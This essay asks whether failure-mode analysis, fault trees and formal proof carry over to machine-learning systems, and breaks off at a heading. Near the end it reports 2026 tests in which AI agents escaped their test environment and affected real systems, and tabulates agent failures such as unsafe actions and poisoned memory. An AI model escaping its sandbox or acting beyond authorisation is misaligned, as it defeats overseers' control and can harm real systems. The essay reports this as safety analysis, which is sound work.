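# Do Engineering Safety Methods Such as Failure-State Enumeration Carry Over to Machine-Learning Systems?

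## What do engineers do when they enumerate failure states?

Safety engineers try to keep machines, plants and vehicles from harming people, property or the environment. Much of their daily work consists of going through a design, listing the ways it can fail, ranking them, and adding a countermeasure for each one that matters. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) dates the rigorous forms of this practice mostly to the years after the Second World War, when civil aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and the American missile programmes each developed a form to suit its own problems. In the missile programmes, four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service, and correcting the design would have cost so much that the military retired the system. Its replacement, Minuteman, was the first weapon whose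 contract required a formal safety programme.

Many systems now include functions that came from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A system with at least one such function is a *learned system*. Training starts with a mathematical function that has many adjustable values. An algorithm feeds it examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the values slightly, repeating this until the two agree well enough. Engineers call the result a model. A car's pedestrian detector, for example, is trained on photographs in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian, and none of its code describes what a pedestrian looks like. The brakes, the wiring and most of the software in the same car can be conventional. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data act as an incomplete specification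 of the learned part, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

Failure lists can work on machine-learning systems only if those systems meet the conditions the lists depend on. Those conditions are easiest to see in a machine without machine learning.

### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers use several everyday words in fixed senses. A *fault* is a defect in a component or design that can lead to a failure, such as a hairline crack in a pump shaft. A *failure* is an event in which a system does not do what its requirements demand, as when the shaft breaks and the water stops. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) place an *error* between the two, meaning a wrong internal state that may or may not affect the system's outward behavior. They note that a fault can lie dormant until something activates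 it, and that a system can fail either by departing from its specification, the statement of what it should do, or by following a specification that described the job badly.

A *failure mode* is a class of ways a component or function can fail, such as "valve stuck shut". A *failure state* is one particular configuration of the system and its surroundings in which the system fails, such as this valve stuck shut with the vessel 60 per cent full at 180 degrees, the pump off and the operator away. One mode can contain more states than anyone could write out, so engineers list modes instead.

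A *hazard* is a system state that leads to harm when conditions around the system are also bad. For example, a vessel above its rated pressure is a hazard, even though it injures someone only if it bursts while they are nearby.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system works as required for a stated time under stated conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on the whole system and its surroundings. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with Leveson's example of a pressure tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that lets gas out early can be safer, even though its walls are less reliable. Leveson also points to serious accidents in which every component worked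 exactly as specified, a problem that a later method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), addresses directly.

### A failure table for one reactor

A widely used form of the list is *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA. People who know different aspects of a system work as a team to break it into parts or steps, ask how each can fail, and record the answers in a table. Suppose a device has a heater that warms a chemical mixture in a closed vessel, a pump that circulates cooling water to hold the temperature down, and a relief valve that opens if the pressure climbs too high. Four rows of its table might look like this:

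| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump | Stops | Motor burns out | Pressure rises until the relief valve opens | 7 | 2 | 2 | 28 | Flow alarm |
| Heater | Stuck on | Relay contacts weld together | Pressure rises until the relief valve opens | 7 | 2 | 4 | 56 | Second relay in series |
| Relief valve | Stuck shut | Residue glues it to its seat | None, until the pressure rises; then the vessel bursts | 10 | 3 | 9 | 270 | Monthly test |
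| Relief valve | Leaks | Worn spring | Vapour escapes unseen up the vent; product lost | 5 | 6 | 9 | 270 | New spring every year |

S (severity), O (occurrence) and D (detection) each run from 1 to 10, where 10 means the most severe effect, the most frequent failure, or the failure people are least likely to notice in time. Their product is the *risk priority number* (RPN), which teams use to decide what to fix first. *Application of failure mode and effect analysis in managing catheter-related blood stream infection* (Li, He and Wang, 2017) describes a typical case from an intensive care unit. The team listed 25 failure modes in the use of central venous catheters, took immediate action on those with an RPN of 100 or more, and scored them again after the changes. With the same threshold, the reactor team would work on both valve rows and leave the pump alone.

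The multiplication is the weakest part of the method. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out the objections, most of them from an earlier critique by Bowles. The scores are ordinal, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying such scores gives a number with no clear meaning. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest three are 1,000, 900 and 810. The same number can also stand for very different risks. In the two valve rows, 270 marks a slow loss of product in one and a burst vessel in the other.

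The effect of raising a score by one point also varies erratically. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Raising severity by one point gives 256 for the first failure and 216 for the second, so the far more severe failure now ranks lower. Teams also have no single settled way of arriving at the scores. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) found that different scoring procedures ranked the same failure modes differently, and that opinions varied considerably within one team.

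None of this affects the rows of the table. A team can keep the table without calculating the product, which the US military's ranking method doesn't use. Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), analysts pick one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels, then read the risk off a grid. A catastrophic outcome always ranks at least "medium" unless the hazard has been eliminated.

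### The fault tree for the same reactor

An FMEA of this kind lists failures one at a time. The pump scores only 28 because the relief valve serves as a backup, but the vessel bursts if both fail, and no row gives the probability that both will. A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction, from one bad event back to the combinations of faults that can cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

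```
Vessel bursts
└─ AND
   ├─ Pressure passes the vessel's limit
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Cooling pump stops      1 in 1,000
   │     └─ Heater stuck on         1 in 2,000
   └─ Relief valve stuck shut       1 in 100
```

Suppose that the pump stops in a given year with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and that the valve is stuck with a probability of 1 in 100 at the moment when it should open. If the two are independent, the chance of both is the product:

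1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The heater branch adds 1/2,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 200,000, which brings the total to about 1.5 in 100,000 a year. Analysts call the pairs "pump and valve" and "heater and valve" the tree's minimal cut sets, meaning the smallest combinations that cause the top event. Because the valve is in both pairs, halving its chance of sticking would halve the total, while halving the pump's failure rate would cut the total by only a third. The tree therefore gives engineers a reason in real units to spend money on the valve first, which the RPN could not.

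This arithmetic is valid only if the failures are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one event such as a build-up of residue disables both the pump and the valve, would make the true figure far higher.

Engineers developed fault tree analysis on complex programmes such as Minuteman, and the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The standard guide to fault trees is the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned away from such probability estimates after an early calculation gave a very low chance of mission success. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In practice, the two methods complement each other, since an engineer can use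 an FMEA to find which hazards a broken part may cause, then draw a fault tree to find what else could cause them.

### Countermeasures and the corrective-action loop

A *countermeasure* is a change or added device that prevents a listed failure, detects it or limits its effect. The Department of Defense ranks countermeasures by effectiveness, and the ranking fits the reactor well.

1. Design the hazard out. The chemists find a reaction that gives off no gas, and there is no pressure to relieve.
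2. Alter the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe, for instance with a smaller vessel.
3. Add an engineered barrier such as the relief valve, which interrupts the sequence once it has begun.
4. Detect the condition and warn people, with a pressure alarm.
5. Fall back on signs, procedures, training and protective clothing.

Measures lower in the order depend more on somebody noticing and acting in time. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure, the Department tells its programmes to avoid relying only on the lowest category. Analysts cannot record any hazard as "eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings. Barriers can also introduce new failures, and the relief valve that protects the reactor added two rows to the table. Leveson cites a figure that 70 to 90 per cent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the early phases of a project, so a team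 that analyses a finished plant can often do little except add protective devices.

Engineers always have to revise their list of failure states once a system is in use. When operators report a failure, investigators look for its cause, designers change the system so that the same cause cannot act again, and somebody checks that the change works and updates the list. The Department of Defense requires a tracking system that records, for every hazard, the assessed risk, the chosen countermeasure, the proof that it works, and the authority that accepted the remaining risk. If accident reports from the field reveal a new hazard, or a higher risk from a known one, that authority has to decide again whether to accept the risk.

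An older form of the loop is called "fly-fix-fly": fly the aircraft, fix what caused the crash, and fly again. Leveson credits it with much of the success of commercial aviation and says it worked because airliner designs change slowly, so the lessons of one crash still apply to the next aircraft. When manufacturers introduced electronic flight controls and computer displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of errors.

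The loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999 is a more serious case. The analysts had considered only problems from earlier launches. They rated the generation of a software constant as low risk because it had never caused trouble, but it became one of the critical factors in the loss of the satellite, worth 800 million dollars, and its launcher, worth 433 million. A loop of this kind fixes problems that have already occurred, so preventing new ones depends entirely on how complete the original list was.

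### How complete are the lists?

Hospital researchers have tested this by giving the same process to separate teams. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited two multidisciplinary groups within one English hospital trust, and each ran its own FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics given by infusion. Both groups divided the process into the same main steps and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Their severity and detection scores also differed widely, as did the resulting risk priority numbers, so the two groups ranked different failures highest.

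The team then compared the lists with 22 relevant incident reports from three years in the trust's database. Thirteen were of a type that the groups had foreseen. Of the nine that neither group had foreseen, two concerned a drug prescribed by the wrong route and seven concerned missed doses, the most common kind of report in the database. Twenty-two reports are a small sample, and staff do not report everything, but missed doses are not unusual.

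In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) varied both the method and the team. Five staff members at a blood-thinning clinic spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA, and five others spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise. Both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the clinic's work. The FMEA group found 72 risks and the other group found 61. Fewer than half the risks on each list had a match on the other, and none of the 12 risks the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match.

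One can estimate how many risks both groups missed from the overlap between their lists, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If partial matches count as halves, the lists of 72 and 61 risks share about 23, which gives an estimated total of roughly 190 (72 × 61 ÷ 23). The two workshops together found about 110. The estimate assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. If both groups tended to pick the obvious risks, the real total is higher.

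Some gaps arose because the diagram stopped at the clinic's boundary, whereas earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients pass from one service to another. Someone in the FMEA group also asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the question did not fit the structure of the exercise and did not appear in the results.

A study from Sri Lanka points the other way. For *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) had two teams of pharmacists analyse how one hospital dispenses drugs to outpatients. The teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and 69 of the 90 entries were common to both. After merging similar entries, the researchers reported 24 shared failure modes, 10 from the first team alone and 8 from the second. The fish-counting arithmetic would put the total at about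 45, of which the teams had found 42. That is close to complete, but the teams were far from independent, because all the members were pharmacists in one department and one researcher led every meeting of both teams. Even so, their scores differed. One team gave a wrong dose or frequency copied onto a label a risk priority number of 36, and the other gave it 6.

Similar people with one facilitator, then, can produce similar lists, but changing the people or the method turns up many new entries. These processes depend on human staff, often with participants new to the method, and reliability engineers analysing a pump on the bench may well do better. They still could not prove that nothing is missing. *Safety* states that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee to find every hazard and every cause. Completeness is therefore the wrong standard for a learned system, because conventional practice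 does not meet it either. The lists are useful because they help engineers find many real problems early and give them a place to record the rest through the corrective loop.

### What the methods lean on

Five conditions make this work, and the reactor meets all of them so easily that they are easy to overlook.

The reactor's makers have specified which temperatures and pressures are acceptable, so everyone can agree on whether it has failed. Without such a *specification*, an FMEA team cannot fill in the second column of its table.

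A safety or reliability claim holds only within a stated range of conditions and inputs, called the *operating envelope*. Leveson describes an Atlas missile accident that happened outside this envelope. The designers of a silo elevator had sized its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, but had not considered that the crew would have to lower the fuelled missile again during a test. The drive held the missile until the last five feet of the descent, then could no longer hold it. The resulting explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

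The reactor consists of parts with known functions, so an engineer who knows what a pump does can work out what happens when it stops. According to the National Academies, safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system".

The system's *failures must repeat or have stable rates*. Either is enough, and they serve different purposes. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the textbook that uses the pressure tank, contrasts a steel axle with a software bug. Axles break at random, but statistical models can predict the rate from load and corrosion, so an engineer can write "1 in 1,000" beside a component. A bug has no such rate, but it occurs whenever a particular input triggers it, so a programmer can reproduce, find and remove it.

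Finally, these calculations rely on *independence between barriers*. The figure of 1 in 100,000 came from multiplying two modest probabilities. Engineers get the very low accident figures for nuclear plants in the same way, because an accident requires a disturbance and the failure of both the protection system and the physical barriers. Leveson notes that engineers justify the multiplication on the grounds that each layer works on a different physical principle, and that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this justification. Two copies of a program fail on the same input, and even separately written versions often share bugs.

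## Is having too many failure states to list peculiar to AI?

A common objection to listing a learned system's failure states is that nobody could finish the list. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector takes 224-by-224-pixel pictures as input, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, and no engineer can list all the ones in which the detector will miss a person.

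People who expect the methods to transfer often answer that ordinary software has the same problem. Their argument goes like this:

1. Nobody can list the failure states of a learned system.
2. Nobody can list those of a large conventional program either.
3. Some conventional programs are dependable all the same.
4. So the number of failure states cannot, by itself, rule the methods out.

Few people dispute the first step of this argument. The conclusion is modest, because it removes an objection to using these methods on learned systems without showing that they work there. Most of the disagreement is about what lets the methods work on conventional programs, which also have too many failure states to list, and whether learned systems have it too.

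### How many cases a small program has

Take a function that averages two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits. Each number can have 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so there are 2^64 possible pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to get through them:

2^64 ÷ 10^9 per second ≈ 1.84 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

This function has no memory, clock or user. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) describe a still simple device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each. It has 10^20 input combinations, more than five times as many as the function, and the few hundred tests that many development budgets allow would cover almost none of them.

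A program can have too many failure states to list even when it has only one fault. The obvious way to write the averaging function is to add the two numbers and halve the result. But a 32-bit number can't go above 4,294,967,295, and on many machines a larger sum wraps round and starts again from zero. The average of three billion and three billion then comes out as 852,516,352. Almost half of all pairs have a sum that is too large, which gives about nine billion billion failure states. No one could list them, but they can all be described as cases where the sum does not fit in 32 bits, and a single change to the code removes them all.

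Software engineers wrote about programs having too many states to list long before machine learning was in wide use. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that programs have orders of magnitude more states than the computers they run on. He attributed much of their unreliability to the difficulty of listing those states, let alone understanding them. He also observed that a program grows by adding different parts rather than repeating old ones, so an engineer can't check one part and assume the rest are like it.

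A year earlier, David Parnas had resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he gave a second reason for distrusting large programs: they are discontinuous. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so one test covers all lighter loads. With a program, a correct result at one value doesn't guarantee a correct result at the next. The averaging function is right when the sum is 4,294,967,295, but wrong by more than two billion when the sum is one higher.

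Having too many failure states to list is not peculiar to AI, and practising programmers still describe the same problem in their own work. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) reckons that a complex system deals with trillions of different types of events, and he regards bugs as the normal result.

### A dispute among safety engineers

In June 2023 the same question came up on the System Safety mailing list. Les Chambers (2023) had warned in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* that neural networks were replacing code, and that code review and verification would disappear with it. Bertrand Ricqué, a safety standards expert at the defence electronics company Safran, replied that AI was not the problem. He argued that current safety practice requires an exhaustive, deterministic link between the losses engineers want to prevent and the states of the system, and that the practice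 fails if anything breaks this link, whether AI or something else.

When Chambers asked for an example, Ricqué described two ways engineers justify a system today. They may let a function, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, run on its own if they can define every state that leads to a loss and keep the probability of those states tolerably low. Otherwise they keep a human in control, who must at least be able to perceive and interpret what is going on. He argued that the first approach fails for AI because a training set is finite and the range of situations is practically infinite, so the share it covers is zero. The second, he said, would fail even without AI if a video screen replaced a car's windscreen.

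The windscreen example supports the four-step argument only weakly. A video screen may stop the driver from seeing the road, but it doesn't give the car more failure states than anyone can list. Ricqué's division is more useful because it applies equally to a few hundred tests of a device with 10^20 settings. It also proves less than it appears to, because a tiny share of the cases can be informative if the rest resemble it, just as pollsters learn a good deal from a thousand voters.

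Chambers agreed that nobody can identify every dangerous situation, but thought that engineers could still find the most probable ones and deal with them. He had spent ten years on the computer control of chemical reactors. In the 1970s, a separate safety authority wrote an "abort" program for those reactors. It recognised well-established dangerous states and moved the reactor to a safe one, usually by shutting it down. It could also override the control software, which another team had written. Chambers recalled that the program was primitive by later standards but very effective. He wanted a separate "abort" AI to do the same for AI systems, by recognising "evil and dealing with it".

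An engineer writing an abort program needs to know the dangerous states of the reactor, not how the control software might go wrong. In a simple vessel like the one with the cooling pump and the relief valve, checking the pressure against a limit would cover the worst of those states. The same check would work whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network was running the pump. This is a real argument that abort programs carry over to machine-learning systems, and it makes the number of failure states in the controller almost irrelevant.

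However, this approach works only where instruments can detect the danger. No instrument measures evil, and a pressure reading can't show whether the shape ahead of a car is a child. Choosing the most probable dangers also leaves out rare but severe ones, as happened with the Milstar satellite.

Ricqué was not persuaded. The best error rate he had seen in automotive systems was about 3.3 in 1,000, and he proposed not discussing whether to accept such systems until tests showed rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million. Chambers called that attitude "foolish in the extreme", because the technology would be developed before the standards were ready.

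### What programmers use instead of a list

The third step needs care, because a great deal of conventional software is not dependable. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* goes through nine well-known losses, from the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, and in all of them the software ran exactly as its programmers had written it. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the navigation unit shut down and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the nozzle control program took for flight data. An FMEA of the parts would have missed such a case. (The tenth entry is the language model that drew up the list, because it had named the same trading disaster twice.)

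Programmers can therefore make software dependable without a complete list of failure states, starting with a specification. "Return half the sum, rounded down" defines the right answer for all 2^64 pairs. Keles points out that specifications get harder to write the closer software comes to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe exactly, and a user interface to the seat, for which there are only guidelines, demands and taste. Large parts of many conventional programs therefore have no firm definition of a correct result, and neither does a pedestrian detector.

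The second is to divide the program into modules that people can check separately. If a program has ten parts and each accepts 1,000 possible inputs, the parts together have 10^30 combinations. But if each part works correctly regardless of the others, 10,000 tests are enough, because the cases add up instead of multiplying. Separate tests are no longer enough if the parts use different conventions for the data they exchange. On the Mars Climate Orbiter mission, one module worked in pounds of force, while the software that used its output expected newtons. Each could have passed its own tests, but the mismatch cost 327 million dollars.

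### Most software failures need only a few conditions

A third reason ordinary software is easier to test than the raw count suggests is that its failures usually depend on only a few input conditions. Richard Kuhn and several co-authors found this by going through failure reports and counting how many conditions had to coincide to set off each failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that testing every pair of conditions would have exposed 97 per cent of 109 flaws in medical devices. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70 per cent of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

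*Combinatorial Software Testing*, a later article by the same group reprinted in LogiGear Magazine, breaks down the server's failures. About 40 per cent came from a single value, such as a file name that was too long. Another 30 per cent required two values together, and in all almost 90 per cent involved three or fewer.

If no failure needs more than six conditions, a tester only has to make sure that every combination of six settings appears in at least one test. The table below gives the numbers for the device with 20 inputs and 10 settings each. Real test suites need more tests than the minimum, but the gap between the last two rows is so wide that this hardly matters.

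| Settings that must coincide | Combinations to cover | Smallest conceivable number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,140,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | about 39 billion | 1 million |
| All 20 | 10^20 | 10^20 |

The US standards institute NIST, where Kuhn worked, describes such testing as "effectively exhaustive", but the LogiGear reprint itself calls the results "not conclusive". Researchers can only study failures that somebody noticed, and a failure that needs seven conditions at once will rarely occur, so it may go unreported for years. Kuhn and colleagues add that the shortcut doesn't apply if a program's results depend on complicated sequences of events. Testers must also divide continuous inputs such as temperature into ranges whose values the program treats alike.

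It is less clear why the pattern exists. A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) offers one clue, a count of the variables in 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software. Most conditions mention very few variables, and the distribution looks much like that of failures in untested programs. This makes sense because a condition such as "if the pressure is high and the valve is shut" combines two variables, so whether a mistake in it causes a failure will depend on both.

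A neural network contains no such lines, and the pedestrian detector's answer can depend on all 150,528 colour values in its input at once. If the clue is right, the best explanation for the rule of six does not apply to learned systems. The rule might still hold for larger features of a scene, such as darkness, rain and black clothing, but somebody would have to measure that, because the failures in these studies came from hand-written programs.

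### Proof, and how cheap it has become

The last method is mathematical proof, which covers all the cases at once. For example, the averaging function can be repaired by having it return *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2, where *a* is the smaller number, *b* is the larger, and the half is rounded down. Since *a* is no larger than *b*, the difference *b* − *a* is at least zero and no larger than *b*, so it fits in 32 bits. Half the difference is no larger than the whole difference, so adding it to *a* gives at most *b*, which also fits. This proves that the sum cannot overflow for any pair, without the 585 years it would take to test them all.

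Computers can check proofs of this kind step by step, but for a long time only specialists could write them. The best-known is for seL4, the small core of an operating system. This machine-checked proof shows that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C follow their specification for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Few companies would pay for the work it took. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of code.

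In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring proof into mainstream software engineering, and within a year Keles considered this hard to dispute. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example, its work with the company Theorem. The two companies started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's language model Claude turned the tests for 123 open-source libraries into claims about all inputs, and then proved them.

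EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and during the work Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on the far more common x86 processors.

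The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, while the number of pictures the pedestrian detector can receive has about 362,000 digits. Each of those libraries therefore has a vastly larger input space than the detector, yet a proof has covered it. This is the best evidence for the fourth step. The detector is hard to vouch for because of something other than the number of possible inputs.

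These proofs establish particular properties, which a library could satisfy while silently returning a wrong answer. The proofs also assume a model of the processor and of Linux. Keles would like people to name the verified properties instead of saying "formally verified software". He notes that even CompCert and seL4, the field's most admired products, turned out to have bugs.

Tolmach and Klaus worry more about the statements that AI systems choose to prove. In one of their examples, a model had to translate a deliberately wrong calculation into formal terms: if 3^*x* is 5, then 3^(*x*+2) is 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the premise is impossible, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise. A proof checker would therefore accept the wrong answer. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult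 part becomes deciding what to prove. "Does not crash" is an unusually easy choice because nearly everyone wants it, but engineers could prove it about the code that runs a pedestrian detector without learning whether the detector detects pedestrians.

### The case that learned systems lack these tools

David Manheim argued in 2024 that people should not think of a trained model as software. Programmers write software as instructions, test it against cases chosen in advance, and correct the source code when something goes wrong. Nobody chose the numbers inside a trained model, and new models don't come with a list of required features to check. When a model misbehaves, its developers train it further or reword its instructions, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

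Several programmers objected that running a model is executing code. They also said Manheim made ordinary software sound better than it is, since real programs often have wrong tests or none, and many bugs appear only with certain inputs. One engineer noted that designers of autonomous vehicles already wrap their models in conventional code, which applies the brakes or hands over to a simpler controller when the model's confidence is low. Manheim agreed that systems engineering applies to learned systems, but held that they have their own failure modes and that engineers should start from those. Another reader said AI relates to software as people relate to chemistry. Bodies run on chemical reactions, and drugs sometimes help, but chemistry is seldom the best way to explain why somebody did something.

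Much of this disagreement was over the meaning of a word. Both sides accepted that no one wrote the model's numbers and that conventional code surrounds them. In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten is more precise about what is missing. Boiten, a professor of cyber security, worked for twenty years on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to check that systems meet their specifications. He considers the field's central idea to be compositionality, which means that people can understand a system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Compositionality made it possible to reduce 10^30 combinations to 10,000 tests.

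Engineers know the exact formula for every artificial neuron in a large neural network and how the neurons connect, but Boiten argues that this knowledge doesn't help them much in predicting what the whole network will do. They can't verify the network piece by piece, because the pieces don't correspond to functions. They also can't say how much of the network a test has exercised, because all of it takes part in every calculation. They can only test the entire system, and such tests "can never represent more than a drop in the ocean". When developers retrain the network to correct one error, they may introduce others anywhere. Boiten concludes that a responsible professional should keep current AI out of serious applications.

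One item on Boiten's list, an input space too large for exhaustive testing, repeats the second step of the argument and also applies to the averaging function. The missing modules are a real difference. But he overstates the trouble with retraining when he writes that regression testing, which means running old tests again after a change, is "not possible". Developers can still rerun the tests, but they can no longer assume that a function still works because nobody touched it. He also concedes that software engineering has had less success with properties of conventional systems that no single part controls, such as security.

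The replies to Boiten were less substantial than those to Manheim. The technology blog Techdirt endorsed his essay and went further, claiming that nobody can usefully test such systems even to find out how unreliable they are. That claim is too strong. A tester can estimate a failure rate without understanding a system's internals, within limits that depend on the number of tests and how closely they match real use.

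Boiten himself allows two exceptions. He accepts AI as a component in a narrow role where something else can reliably detect its errors, and he sees promise in coupling it with theorem proving. The work by Anthropic and Theorem fits both. A small conventional program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, examined every step of Claude's proofs and would have rejected an invalid one. Claude was opaque and had more failure states than anyone could count. Nobody listed them, and no person could read 180 million lines to look for errors. The results were still dependable because of the kernel's check, provided that people had chosen the right properties to prove.

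A car has no equivalent of Rocq to check whether the detector has missed someone. Conventional and learned systems both have too many failure states to list, so that can't be what rules the methods out for learned systems. It is still an open question whether learned systems have adequate replacements for specifications, modules, simple interactions and proof, and the answer may well differ between a proof-writing model and a pedestrian detector.

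## What does a failure mode analysis of a learned system contain?

An FMEA starts by dividing the system into parts, which is easy for the reactor but not for a trained model. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) quotes a research scientist who found the functions inside large models very hard to assess "because the boundaries are not there anymore".

Practitioners avoid this problem by analysing what surrounds the model. A *process FMEA* covers the steps of making the model, so its rows list mistakes in collecting data, training or testing. A *product FMEA* covers the whole system in use, including the model, databases, software tools, permissions and people.

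### How the making of a model can go wrong

Manufacturers mostly use process FMEAs on production lines. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics, treats model development as a production line with eleven steps. These run from requesting data, through cleaning, training and tuning, to deploying the model and analysing feedback from its use. The paper lists 37 potential failures across the steps and suggests a mitigation for each. Teams add their own severity, occurrence and detection scores in the usual columns.

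The fifth step, "Preprocess Data", turns raw recordings into a form a training program can use. Its failure mode is insufficient preprocessing. Analysts look for the causes with guide words, which are short prompts for ways a step can fail.

| Guide word | Cause | Recommended practice |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
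| Incorrect | Wrong scaling, which distorts relationships in the data | Automated tools that create and evaluate features |
| Too little | Too little work on the features, the quantities the model receives as input | A record of every transformation |

Suppose a car's laser distance sensor often loses its signal in heavy rain, and a script deletes every camera picture that has no distance reading. The training set then contains hardly any pictures of heavy rain. The pedestrian detector will still score well on test pictures filtered by the same script, but it will start to fail when the car drives in heavy rain. A standard procedure that requires engineers to check what the missing readings have in common would prevent this.

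The other two practices address their causes less well. A tool that creates new features doesn't check whether somebody scaled the old ones correctly, and a record of transformations helps engineers find a bad one later but doesn't prevent it. The entry for the deployment step is better. A model that keeps learning from live data may learn something wrong that nobody has tested, and Schmitt and colleagues recommend switching such learning off, which removes the hazard by design.

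FMEA carries over easily to a development pipeline because people know what each step is for and can repeat a step that went wrong. But the analysis ends with the finished model. The table can show that biased data may produce a bad detector, but not which pedestrians the detector will miss or what the car will do then. Schmitt and colleagues also left a worked demonstration of the method's benefits for a later publication, so their case for it rests on plausibility.

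### How the deployed system can go wrong

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose an "AI-FMEA" for systems in use, which covers failures at four levels. They mainly have in mind *agents*, which are language models that can call software tools, keep notes and take many steps towards a goal.

The component level covers ordinary failures of the model, its data or the infrastructure, such as a wrong prediction. At the level of the operating loop, the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on an old note or retries forever, though each output may look plausible. The conduct level covers actions outside the agent's authorisation and breaches of honesty or privacy. The fourth level, network and governance, covers losses that arise between several agents or in the organisation that oversees them.

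The summary table has twelve rows. These four give an idea of the rest:

| Level | Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Distribution drift | New users, sensors or policies | Rising errors on a fixed set of test cases | Monitoring, renewed evaluation |
| Loop | Stale or poisoned memory | Notes that never expire; no rule for conflicts | The same unsupported claim keeps coming back | Filters on what enters memory; expiry |
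| Loop and conduct | Unsafe action | Ambiguous instructions; too many permissions | Attempted destructive command | Minimal permissions; independent gate; rollback |
| Network | Information loss | Agents pass on free-form summaries | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Structured handoffs with extracts from the source |

The unsafe-action row would be familiar to safety engineers. Its main control is a separate program that checks each action against a list of permitted ones, and the agent cannot override it. Information loss is less familiar. If one agent summarises a 40-page inspection report for a second, which summarises it again for a third, the only sentence about a cracked valve can disappear even though both summaries were reasonable. Passing the original sentence along with the summary is an easy remedy.

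One incident can involve all four levels. In some 2026 tests of hacking ability, agents escaped the test environment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues place the agent's discovery of a network path at the component level and its failure to stop in the operating loop. They class the unauthorised effects as conduct and the weak oversight of the test as governance. The levels are therefore most useful as four places to look for causes, since an analyst who files each incident under one level would miss most of its causes.

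### A full row for a superseded procedure

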